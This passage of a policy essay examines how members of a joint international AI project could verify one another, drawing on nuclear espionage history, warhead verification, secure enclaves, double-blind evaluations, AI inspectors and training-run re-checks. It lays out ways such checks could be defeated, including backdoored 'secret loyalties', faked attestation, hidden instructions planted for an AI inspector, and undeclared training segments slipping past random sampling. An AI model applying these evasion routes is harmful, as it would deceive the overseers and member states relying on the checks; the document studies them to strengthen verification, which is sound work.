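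Careful vetting might have done more. The Scientist's *The Fuchs Case* reports that Fuchs was known to be a communist even before he reached England in 1933. But neither vetting nor excluding the British would have stopped every leak. David Greenglass, an American army sergeant, also passed secrets out of Los Alamos, and Soviet agents had sources in the project's laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago. American counterintelligence learned of the Los Alamos leaks only after the war. Codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 by deciphering an old Soviet message that contained one of his reports.

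According to the National Counterintelligence Center history, investigators found no German spying on the project during the war. Compartments may have helped, but the project also relied on censorship, vetting and surveillance, so it is hard to say how much.

The scientists were more certain that compartments slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that the project could have had the bomb 18 months earlier if researchers had realised sooner that they could produce enough of the right uranium. He said they had failed to put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". The 18 months are one critic's estimate, and Groves believed that compartments made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. But the three inspectors face the same difficulty that Szilard described.

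Compartments also made it harder for staff to recognise wrongdoing. Most workers did not know what their plant was making, and officials gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of the process and the product. If the leaders of an AI project misled staff in the same way, an engineer who repeated batch 41 twenty times would have no reason to alert anyone.

### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

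Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop and use centrifuges together through Urenco. In Hansard (1979), the record of the British parliament, a minister explained that the three governments agreed the security rules together and each applied them on its own territory. A joint commission had to give approval before a citizen of any other country could work on the project.

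Khan, a Pakistani citizen, worked for the Dutch contractor FDO from 1972 to 1975. Nonpro Archive's *Part 1* (2021) summarises a British government file on the case. Through a misunderstanding, managers gave him secret Urenco documents although he was cleared only for "restricted" material, a lower grade. Another page of the file lists him as cleared for secret work. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, visited the production area with a writing pad, and took documents home, where his wife helped translate them. Nobody had asked the joint commission to approve him, and a security officer later had to retire for failing to inform it.

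The boundaries that should have stopped Khan were mostly not enforced. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed atmosphere at Almelo, where people without full clearance regularly passed through the centrifuge building, which also housed a snack shop. Access software like RAND's at level 3 could have refused Khan the documents until the commission approved him. But according to the British file, officials also assumed that anyone with a clearance could see information useful for making nuclear weapons, so they didn't ask whether a particular person needed it.

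FDO seems to have had no effective compartments of its own. A secret official inquiry, quoted in a Dutch radio programme's announcement in Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge the company held. Arms Control Wonk (2006) cites Western officials who say Pakistan started with one Urenco design and moved to another around 1985. Khan later helped supply Iran and Libya with machines based on the first design.

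The other partners also learned of the breach late. FDO took Khan off centrifuge work in 1975, after suspicions arose. In Hansard (1980), a British MP asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell London. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, did not dispute the delay but said that a confidential Dutch report covered how far officials had understood what Khan was doing. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports a later claim by Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, that the CIA asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him. If this account is accurate, an outside intelligence service knew about the suspect years before the British government, whose secrets were at stake. A joint AI project could avoid this by requiring the host state to report any suspected theft to every member within days, even if its intelligence service would rather watch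 the suspect.

Urenco later found a way to supply centrifuges without sharing their design. In the 2000s the French nuclear company Areva wanted centrifuges for a new enrichment plant in southern France, so it bought half of Urenco's centrifuge manufacturer. The manufacturer makes and installs the machines, and the French operator runs them but may not examine the technology inside. Urenco's plant in the United States uses centrifuges on similar terms. Because the operating staff never receive the drawings, they cannot take them home as Khan did.

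The operator can still measure the uranium that goes in and comes out to check that it got what it paid for. A government that received a sealed AI model would have no comparably simple way to check it for a secret loyalty.

### How long partners accept less

Britain accepted unequal access in 1943 because it had no good alternative. Two years earlier, when British research was ahead, Roosevelt had offered to coordinate the work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to send a cool reply. In *Crucial?*, Lee (2022) counts this among Churchill's more serious errors in dealing with the Americans. By 1943 the British had concluded that a bomb programme of their own could not affect the outcome of the war in Europe. They joined the American programme on worse terms. In return, their scientists got a place in it, and each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without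 the other's consent.

This acceptance barely outlasted the war. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the State Department official R. Gordon Arneson reports that Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime work and was entitled to help with its plants. President Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. In 1946 Congress passed a law that largely ended the exchange, and in October the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said of the bomb that "we've got to have this thing over here whatever it costs."

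Britain could still bargain with its uranium. Under a temporary arrangement it received half of the new ore, more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 the two governments and Canada agreed on a new arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore and Britain exchanges in nine areas of research. The wartime promise about consent lapsed with the rest of the Quebec Agreement. Arneson concedes that even in those nine areas the Americans shared less than the British wanted.

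Britain went on to build its own weapons. Fakley writes that when the two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958, they found that their separate work over the previous eleven years had been "remarkably similar". The restrictions made Britain rediscover much of what the Americans already knew, but did not stop a partner whose scientists remembered what they had learned at Los Alamos.

Urenco's founders started on more equal terms and stayed together much longer. According to Carnegie Endowment (2013), the Dutch state's company still held a third of the shares in 2012, more than four decades after the treaty. Equal ownership did not protect the designs from Khan, but it gave each partner less reason to leave and start again alone. France and the United States accepted closed centrifuges under different circumstances, since both already had nuclear weapons and wanted the machines mainly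 for civilian fuel.

The smaller founders of Forethought's project would be closer to Britain's position. They would have given up unapproved frontier training of their own, so they could make Attlee's argument if the United States later withheld the training methods. Those with enough chips, and with researchers who had worked inside the project, could also follow Britain's example and build their own models. The founding treaty could make this less likely by listing which methods each member will receive and on what date, so that members don't later have to argue about what "full" cooperation means.

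## Sealed machines that report only an answer

People who inspect a joint project remember what they read and could pass it on years later. The members could instead have a machine read the secrets, release only an answer in a format they agreed on beforehand, and erase everything else. Arms control researchers have worked on such machines for nuclear warheads since the 1990s, and AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders test models in a similar way. A more ambitious idea is an AI inspector inside the project that would read logs and code and return a short verdict.

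### Checking a warhead without seeing it

When a state promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors need to know that the object in the container is a warhead and not a dummy. They cannot look inside, because the design would help other countries build a bomb. An information barrier measures the object, compares the result with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passed.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began building an information barrier together in 2007. Their report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes a battery-powered box of ordinary commercial parts, connected to a gamma-ray detector. The box checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above a threshold that indicates weapons-grade material. The exact ratio, which a state may consider secret, stays inside the box. The team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay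 in Scotland in 2012 and later made it more accurate.

Such a device has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that a "pass" is true. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. The two checks interfere with each other. The device will probably stay with the host before use, so the inspector must worry about tampering. After use it has handled secret data, so the host has good reason not to let the inspector take it apart. The UK government requires both sides to confirm that any equipment follows an agreed specification, cannot acquire secrets and does only its task. Britain and Norway found this easier because they designed their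 device together, so each side knew what was in it.

A reliable device can still give a worthless answer if inspectors know too little about its surroundings. In a 2010 exercise, British experts played the host and Norwegian experts played the inspectors. The host put security first, so it withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. The inspectors could not tell whether the host could fake the measurement, and they left without a workable inspection plan. An overseer who received a "pass" from a sealed computer in a data centre would have the same problem if the host state refused to explain the room, the wiring or the power supply.

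The British-Norwegian box tests a single attribute, so once the two sides agree on a threshold, the host knows what a substitute needs to pass. A small piece of weapons-grade plutonium, for example, has the same isotope ratio as a whole warhead. A stricter method compares each object with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This catches more substitutions but requires a detailed measurement of the design, which the host would rather avoid.

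### Comparing two objects and learning nothing else

Glaser and colleagues proposed not recording the design at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob counts 449 marbles in each bucket, he knows that the bags matched, but he can't tell how many of the 449 came from a bag.

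The three researchers developed the physics in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). A beam of fast neutrons passes through the object to a row of detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The detectors have no electronics for either side to tamper with.

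Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with bubbles. If the reference warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles in one detector, and the agreed total is 1,200, the host preloads that detector with 500. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,200, apart from random variation. The inspector could have predicted this result, so it reveals nothing about the warhead's design.

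A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a fake, so the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. Suppose there are ten objects: one genuine reference and nine fakes. The host prepares one genuine preload and nine fake ones. The host escapes if the genuine preload happens to go with the reference, which has a probability of 1/10. Otherwise at least one object will not match its detectors, and the host escapes only if the measurement fails to show it. If that happens 10 percent of the time, the total chance of escape is

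1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19

A second round with a new random choice would lower it to about 0.04.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood, using seven detectors, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. A pattern identical to the reference gave a flat result. Three altered patterns stood out clearly, but when the team replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, the result was less clear, because a valid object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time. The experiment used no nuclear material, so it confirmed the principle but did not show that the system was ready for warheads.

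Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, reviewed the proposal for Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, and found several weaknesses. The test shows only that the objects match each other, so if the reference is an empty container, a row of empty containers will pass. Inspectors therefore need an independent reason to trust the reference and must guard it between visits. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) tests a rival method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and acknowledges that it also depends on a trusted reference.

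Failed tests are also dangerous for the host, because when an object does not match, the result reveals part of the preload and therefore part of the secret design. Even an honest host could reveal something by placing a warhead slightly out of line. If the same small error recurred, inspectors might not see it in any single result but could detect it by combining many. Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector can see that something is wrong but not where.

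Two AI models are much easier to compare than two warheads. A computer can reduce each model's weights to a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly differ if even one weight does. If the hash of the model in service matches the hash of the model that evaluators tested, they are the same model. A mismatch reveals nothing useful about the weights.

Overseers still need a trustworthy reference, because a matching hash is no assurance if the tested model already had a secret loyalty that the evaluators missed. The project also owns the computer that calculates the hash, so it could report the expected hash for a different file. Secure enclaves are meant to prevent such false reports.

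### Testing a model that neither side hands over

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. It could help with AI testing, where evaluators who send their questions to a developer's servers risk revealing them, and a developer who sends out its weights risks having the model stolen. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods neglect the privacy of evaluators' questions, which makes the evaluators' independence and results harder to trust.

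Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets:

1. **Preparation.** The developer and the evaluator agree on what to test and who will receive the result. Each can give the other a mock version of its secret, such as fake questions in the right format, so that the other side can write software to work with it.
2. **Starting the enclave.** One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented server. It can switch the enclave off but cannot look inside. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
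3. **Attestation.** The machine calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads. Each side sends a new random number, and the chip signs the hashes and the number with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. The signature shows that the chip is genuine, and the random number shows that nobody is replaying an old statement. Each side then compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to trust.
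4. **Loading.** The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them. Both sides also upload their code.
5. **Approval.** Each side reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out secret parts if a program confirms that those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. **The run.** The model answers the questions inside the enclave.
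7. **Release.** The enclave sends out the agreed result and shuts down, destroying the memory key.

If the result is a single score, the overseer learns how the model performed, and so does a spy who intercepts the message. A flaw in the approved code could reveal much more to the spy. For example, a marking program could hide pieces of the weights in the decimal places of the score. The two sides can prevent this by rounding the score and limiting the size of the output.

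### Two pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for such tests, tried the approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither Anthropic nor the institute risked a real secret. GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of public biology data for the institute's test. The enclave ran on one of NVIDIA's H100 AI chips in Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that.

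Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real secrets in August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, an American institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

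AVERI decrypted and marked the answers itself, so this enclave released much more than a score. With a more advanced model, those answers might contain dangerous instructions, and a rival could train on them. A joint project could move the marking into the enclave, but the overseers would then have to trust the marking program, because they could not read the answers to check its marks.

The AVERI test used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues therefore want to connect many enclaves into one encrypted cluster. OpenMined and its partners had warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster might leak information about the model.

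Sealing a machine seems to slow it only slightly. Both pilot reports cite a slowdown of less than 5 percent, a figure that comes from NVIDIA's work rather than from measurements in the pilots. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites earlier benchmarks that found less than 7 percent. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey that includes tests with models of up to 70 billion parameters, attributes most of the delay to encrypted transfers between the main processor and the AI chip. It also describes a system that reduces the delay by encrypting data before the chip needs it. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle.

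The 2026 pilot left important gaps. Rewriting Google's software to use only public components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the system to confirm its hash. Google's own service checked the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud, so AVERI's protection against Google depended partly on Google. A member government in a joint project would similarly depend on the host state.

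A project that followed the SL5 draft would face other problems. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclave tests still require all parties to be online at once, which an air-gapped network would prevent unless each member had a secure office on it. The draft's rule on screening incoming questions would also be hard to follow, because staff cannot review questions that the enclave hides from them. A program whose code both sides had approved could screen the questions inside the enclave, but it would miss some attacks.

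### When the host owns the building

Enclaves are meant to protect the user unless the company running the server and the chip's manufacturer work together against the user. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could break the protection without the manufacturer's help. Cloud customers can rely to some extent on guards and locked server rooms, but these are little help against a host state that employs the guards and can study the machine for months.

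If the host state extracts the private key that a chip uses for attestation, it can sign a statement that the correct software is running in an enclave when it is really using an ordinary computer. The overseers will find the signature valid and send their secret questions. The host can then read the questions, give them to a harmless model and return an excellent score. The overseers will have lost both the secrecy of their questions and the assurance that the right model was tested, and nothing in the records will reveal this.

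Thiergart and colleagues describe other weaknesses in current AI chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on an enclave in the server's main processor to separate memory and check code, so a flaw in the enclave can also expose the AI chip. Current chips also lack a defence against composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to smuggle data out. In a double-blind test, checking each function of the blacked-out code separately may therefore not be enough.

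Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. One is a research design called Ascend-CC, which lets the AI chip control its own memory and check the order of its tasks without trusting the main processor. The other is to run only larger blocks of code that someone has verified both separately and in combination. New hardware features take years to develop, so a project would need to approach chip makers long before it needed those features. Scher and Thiergart warn in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a state with ample resources.

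Moving the enclave to another member's territory would protect the test but endanger the weights, because the new host could attack the chip too. The members could instead use a jointly guarded room at the main site, with seals and cameras that no single government controlled. They could also borrow a precaution from the warhead experiment, in which the inspector chooses some detectors to use and can take the others home to check. If the project bought 20 identical servers, inspectors could choose two at random for the enclave and take several others away to dismantle. A host that had tampered with many of them would probably be caught, but the servers in use would still need guarding.

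Even if no one has tampered with the hardware, its security depends on its maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which supply most of this technology, are American companies. Under Forethought's plan, the other founders would have to consider whether the United States could legally compel one of these companies to help it.

### An AI inspector inside the boundary

A fixed program can count operations or mark a test, but it cannot decide whether a training run had an innocent purpose. A capable AI model might be able to. Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people who don't trust each other could use a model as a neutral intermediary. The model would read everyone's secrets in a protected environment and return only the answer they had agreed to share. According to Duddu and He, Shumailov and colleagues recognised that such a model would need attestation and resistance to manipulation, but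 did not explain how to build one.

In a joint project, the inspector could read the training data, the code and the deployment software together, so it could find the connection that the three separate inspectors missed in the batch 41 example. The enclave would afterwards erase everything the inspector had read, so no foreign service could later get that information from the inspector.

Duddu and He built a prototype in which a language model inside an enclave answers free-form questions about private documents. They found that the enclave alone is not enough, because a cleverly worded question can make the model repeat a secret in its answer. They therefore trained the model to resist such questions and had a second model check every answer and rewrite any that leaked a secret. They report that leakage was negligible and that scores on general ability tests fell by less than six percentage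 points. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The same type of model filtered the answers and judged whether they still leaked, so the judge may have missed some of the same leaks as the filter.

Cryptography could hide the documents without relying on a special chip, but Duddu and He cite delays of hundreds of seconds for each word or part of a word. At that rate, a 100-word answer could take many hours.

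The prototype also requires someone to list the secrets in advance. In the experiments, software picked out items such as names and places. A joint project's secrets are harder to define, and whoever writes the list could use it to hide evidence, just as someone redacting a human inspector's report could. The same independent body should therefore control both the list and the redactions.

The members would also have to agree on who trains the inspector. If the project trains it, the people being inspected will have built their own auditor. If one government supplies it, the others may suspect it has a secret loyalty. Attestation can show which inspector ran, but not whether it is honest. Several members could each supply an inspector, and the project could call in human inspectors whenever the verdicts differed. A conspiracy would then have to deceive or corrupt every inspector. The inspectors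 might still share a weakness if their makers had trained them on similar data.

An honest inspector can also make mistakes. If the project left something out of the logs, the verdict would be correct only for the records the inspector saw. A hash can prove which records those were but not whether they were true, so overseers would need separate evidence about the training. Someone could also hide instructions to the inspector in a code comment. If the conspirators had a copy of the inspector, they could keep rewriting their records until it approved them. Its makers would therefore want to hide its weights from the project, and a double-blind enclave could do that if the hardware was secure.

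The members could measure the inspector's reliability by planting schemes in copies of real records. Suppose it finds 90 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of clean records. If the members initially put the chance of a hidden scheme at 1 percent, a clean verdict would lower it to about 0.1 percent. An alarm would raise it to only about 15 percent, because most alarms would be false, so an alarm would justify a closer look but not an accusation. Real conspirators may also be more inventive than the people who plant the test cases, so the true detection rate could be well below 90 percent.

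Scher and Thiergart think an AI system that all sides trusted would be very useful because it could verify complex claims without exposing secrets. But they believe this depends on favourable developments in AI. They also note that the science of evaluating models is still young, so some important properties might remain impossible to verify even with secure hardware running the right model.

### How much a short answer gives away

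An answer with *m* possible values can reveal at most log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits. A yes or no therefore reveals at most one bit, and a choice among four findings (complied, did not comply, inconclusive, access refused) reveals at most two. The answers to *q* such questions reveal at most *q* × log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits in total.

A thousand two-bit verdicts total 250 bytes, a tiny fraction of the terabyte of weights in the earlier example. But 250 bytes can hold about 40 words of text, which may be enough to describe a useful training technique. A single 300-word report could carry about seven times as much as all 1,000 verdicts, and a dishonest inspector could hide a message in its wording.

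A spy who controls the questions could learn a lot from a few answers. Suppose a training setting has one of 1,024 possible values. The spy asks whether it is in the upper half of the range, repeats the question for the half that remains, and knows the exact value after ten answers. A recipe with 20 such settings would take 200 questions. Each question could look like a reasonable check, and nine member governments could ask about 22 each.

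Questions that everyone agrees on in advance reveal much less. If a member is already 99 percent sure that the project will pass a test, the result reveals only about 0.08 bits of information on average, and 100 such tests reveal about eight bits. This resembles the neutron measurement, where an honest host reveals nothing because the inspector already knows what a match looks like. A failed test reveals more, but the members need to know about failures.

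The time a machine takes to answer can also give away information. Language models produce text one piece at a time, so an observer can estimate a hidden answer's length from the delay. Duddu and He solve this by making the model always produce the same amount of text, including padding that the enclave later removes. Their database search also reads every record in a fixed order, because the computer's owner could otherwise see which ones were relevant. A joint project could release all verdicts at a fixed hour and in the same format.

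The members could set an annual limit on the total number of bits in the machine's answers, and count everyone's questions toward it. Somebody would have to approve each question. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes an OpenMined workflow in which the model's owner does this. That arrangement protects the owner's secrets, but in a joint project it would let the leadership refuse any question it disliked. An independent panel could decide instead. The treaty could also reserve part of the limit for questions that the project must answer.

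### Fixed tests and open questions

A sealed machine works best when the members can define a breach precisely before they know the answer. Each of the five claims that a joint project would make about itself has a part they can define this way and a part they cannot:

| Claim | A fixed test can settle | An open question remains |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Does the log add up to less than 10<sup>27</sup> operations? | Is the log complete, and what was the run for? |
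| The deployed model is the tested one | Do the two hashes match? | Does the software around the model change how it behaves? |
| No secret loyalty | Does the model favour the host state on these 5,000 questions? | Would it do so after a trigger that nobody has thought of? |
| Security works | Did the enclave run only signed programs? | Is there a way in that nobody has listed? |
| Who gives the orders | Did two authorised people approve each change to the weights? | Who told them to approve it? |

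A better test can move some questions from the right column to the middle one. For example, once someone discovers that a label on government requests triggers favouritism, the members can add a test that compares answers to the same requests with and without the label. But someone has to think of the label first, and that takes an inspector, human or AI, who is free to follow unexpected clues.

The members could run the fixed tests every day, because an expected pass reveals little, and use AI inspectors less often for the open questions. An alarm alone would be hard to act on, so the inspector would also need to indicate where the problem was. Identifying one file among a million takes only about 20 bits, and a cleared human inspector could start with that file.

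## Checking how a model was trained without seeing it

Even an honest AI inspector will reach the wrong verdict if the records it reads are false. The members of a joint project therefore need a way to check the records, preferably without taking the weights or code out of the building. Under the usual proposal, the project would commit to a full account of its training. Machines that both sides trust would then repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether the results match the account.

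### From declaration to comparison

1. **Declare.** The project lists its chips and describes every job they ran, including the code, the data, the settings and the copies of the model that staff saved along the way. The detailed records stay on site.
2. **Commit.** As the run proceeds, the project gives the members a hash of each part of the record, so they can tell if it alters anything later.
3. **Choose.** The members pick segments at random, a segment being the work between two saved copies. To stop either side from steering the choice, each locks in a secret number before seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine the segments.
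4. **Re-run.** The trusted machines load the copy from the start of each chosen segment and repeat the training.
5. **Compare.** They check their result against the copy saved at the end of the segment, and release only whether the two match.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the machines in step four a trusted cluster. The overseers supply, guard and operate the chips, while the project supervises them and controls everything that leaves the room. A secure enclave could do the same job if its hardware could withstand attacks by the host state.

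Two runs of the same computation may not match exactly, even if no one has cheated, because chips round off numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can vary. Baker and colleagues find that developers can remove this variation with little overhead when they run a finished model, for example by using whole-number arithmetic and recording every random choice. For training, the comparison may have to tolerate small differences.

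A match shows that the declared training would produce the declared model, but a forger might have obtained the model some other way and then invented a training history that leads to it. Forgery is much harder if the project has to start from random weights and process its data in a random order that it did not choose. However, a random order is impossible when the model generates its own training data during training. No one has proved that the known tests would catch every forgery.

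### How many segments to check

If a share *p* of the segments are false and the members check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 1 percent of segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one of them. The length of the training run hardly affects this probability, but rarer faults need more checks. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting false reporting in 0.1 percent of records.

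Re-running parts of the training takes a lot of computing. The training run in the earlier example used 100,000 chips for 100 days. If staff saved a copy of the model about every 14 minutes, the run would have 10,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them, or 3 percent of the work, would take a trusted cluster of 3,000 chips another 100 days. Storing the copies is cheaper than re-running the segments. At the consumer drive price Baker and colleagues cite, storage for 10,000 copies of 1 terabyte each would cost about $450,000, though training software also has to save working data that can take up several times as much space as the weights.

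Random checks are unlikely to catch a violation confined to a few segments. If one of the 10,000 segments is false, 300 checks have a 3 percent chance of finding it. Three false segments raise the chance of finding at least one to about 9 percent. Dividing the run into 100,000 shorter segments would reduce 300 checks to a tenth of the work, but the chance of finding a single false segment would fall to 0.3 percent.

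One segment includes more than enough computation to train a secret loyalty into a model. In the batch 41 example, the model trained on 210,000 labelled conversations. If each had about 800 tokens (words or parts of words), training a model with a trillion parameters on them would take about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a fortieth of the computation in one segment. Conspirators who left these conversations out of the declared data would have a 97 percent chance of escaping the random checks.

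Baker and colleagues describe a related attack in which a forger joins pieces of different training runs. Only the joins are false, so random checks will probably miss them. A better defence is to run a test that needs little computing on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, though a small and careful change might pass. The members could also re-run all of the later training, when developers shape the model's behaviour. If that stage used 1 percent of the computing, repeating it would take a third as much computing as the random sample. Conspirators would then have to make their change earlier, and later training might weaken it.

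### Computing that nobody declared

Re-running can test only the work the project has declared. To look for undeclared work, overseers use compute accounting. They add up the computing the chips could have done and subtract everything the project can show they did. If too little remains for a forbidden run, the chips cannot have carried one out.

The difficulty is measuring what the chips really did. Depending on the task and the software, Baker and colleagues report, a chip may achieve anything from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of its maximum speed. They suggest three ways to estimate the total:

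- assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently, and ask about any extra hours;
- estimate operations from the power the chips drew;
- check that the pattern of power use over time fits the declared jobs.

Each check leaves a margin of error. If the project can account for 90 percent of what its 100,000 chips could do in a year, the other 10 percent would be enough for a secret run of 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than a third the size of the declared one. Scher and Thiergart point to another gap. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations on paper may use 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in practice. A project could claim to have repeated calculations when it had really used the chips for something else.

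Chips at an undeclared site do not appear in the accounts. Governments can look for such sites with satellites, customs records and electricity data, but Wasil and colleagues note that a state could hide a data centre inside a power plant or pump its heat into a large body of water. Tracking chips from the factory is more reliable, although millions are already in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any group of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites and all training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 16 chips would take four years to reach that limit.

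Retraining a finished model is much faster. A thousand hidden chips could do the 10<sup>21</sup> operations of the batch 41 scheme in about half an hour. Sixteen would need about a day and a half, if the model fitted in their memory. The conspirators would first have to get a copy of the weights out of the project, so a bandwidth cap would protect the members from each other as well as from spies. They would then have to bring the altered model back, and if they put it into service under the old name, its hash would not match the final entry in the training record. To avoid this mismatch, they could insert a false segment into the record, or use the altered model somewhere the other members never check.

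### What overseers could use now

Baker and colleagues used earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps outside the chips, and external sensors that measure such things as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle detect every kind of violation, from false declarations to hidden data centres, so a violator would have to defeat all six. However, they expect that determined states could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

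Scher and Thiergart cover many of the same topics and also estimate how long each mechanism would take to develop. The times in years below are their 2024 estimates.

| Mechanism | Proposed by | Access it needs | When it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Both | Private contact with staff | Soon, with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Both | No consent | Now |
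| Chip register, checked by counting chips | Both | Visits to data centres | Under a year |
| Slow links between small groups of chips | Scher and Thiergart | Visits and cameras, but no code | Under a year |
| Matching power use and network activity to known jobs | Both | Sensors on site; temporary access to code in Scher and Thiergart's version | Under two years |
| Re-running parts of declared jobs | Both | Full records, inside a trusted cluster | One to five years |
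| Secure processors attached to existing chips | Both | A visit to fit them | Two to five years |
| Taps on the links between chips | Baker and colleagues | Devices inside the data centre | After more research, and perhaps new hardware |
| Security features inside the chips | Both | Little, once installed | Three to five years |

Slow links are useful because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering text questions does not. For example, a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and only slow external ones could serve a finished model but could not efficiently join a large training run. Members could use this limit to check each other's national data centres without seeing any code. The method would not help inside the joint project, which has to train large models, and advances in training over slow links could make it obsolete.

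The measures that could start soonest mostly rely on people. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer regularly send relevant staff for private talks in a building the overseers control, with every visit lasting the same time so that nobody can tell who reported something. This would conflict with RAND's limits on unsupervised contact. Its effectiveness also depends on how many people know enough to notice a violation. Google's paper on its first Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, but a project that strictly limits what each person knows might need to deceive or recruit only a few of them to hide a violation. The number of people involved will also fall as AI takes over more of the work.

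Features inside the chips would provide the most detailed evidence, but today's chips may have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips avoid some of that expense.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes through. Overseers receive only the hashes, but they can later pick some at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a protected facility for checking. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, and neither has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers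 for a few months, but the design still needs practical testing.

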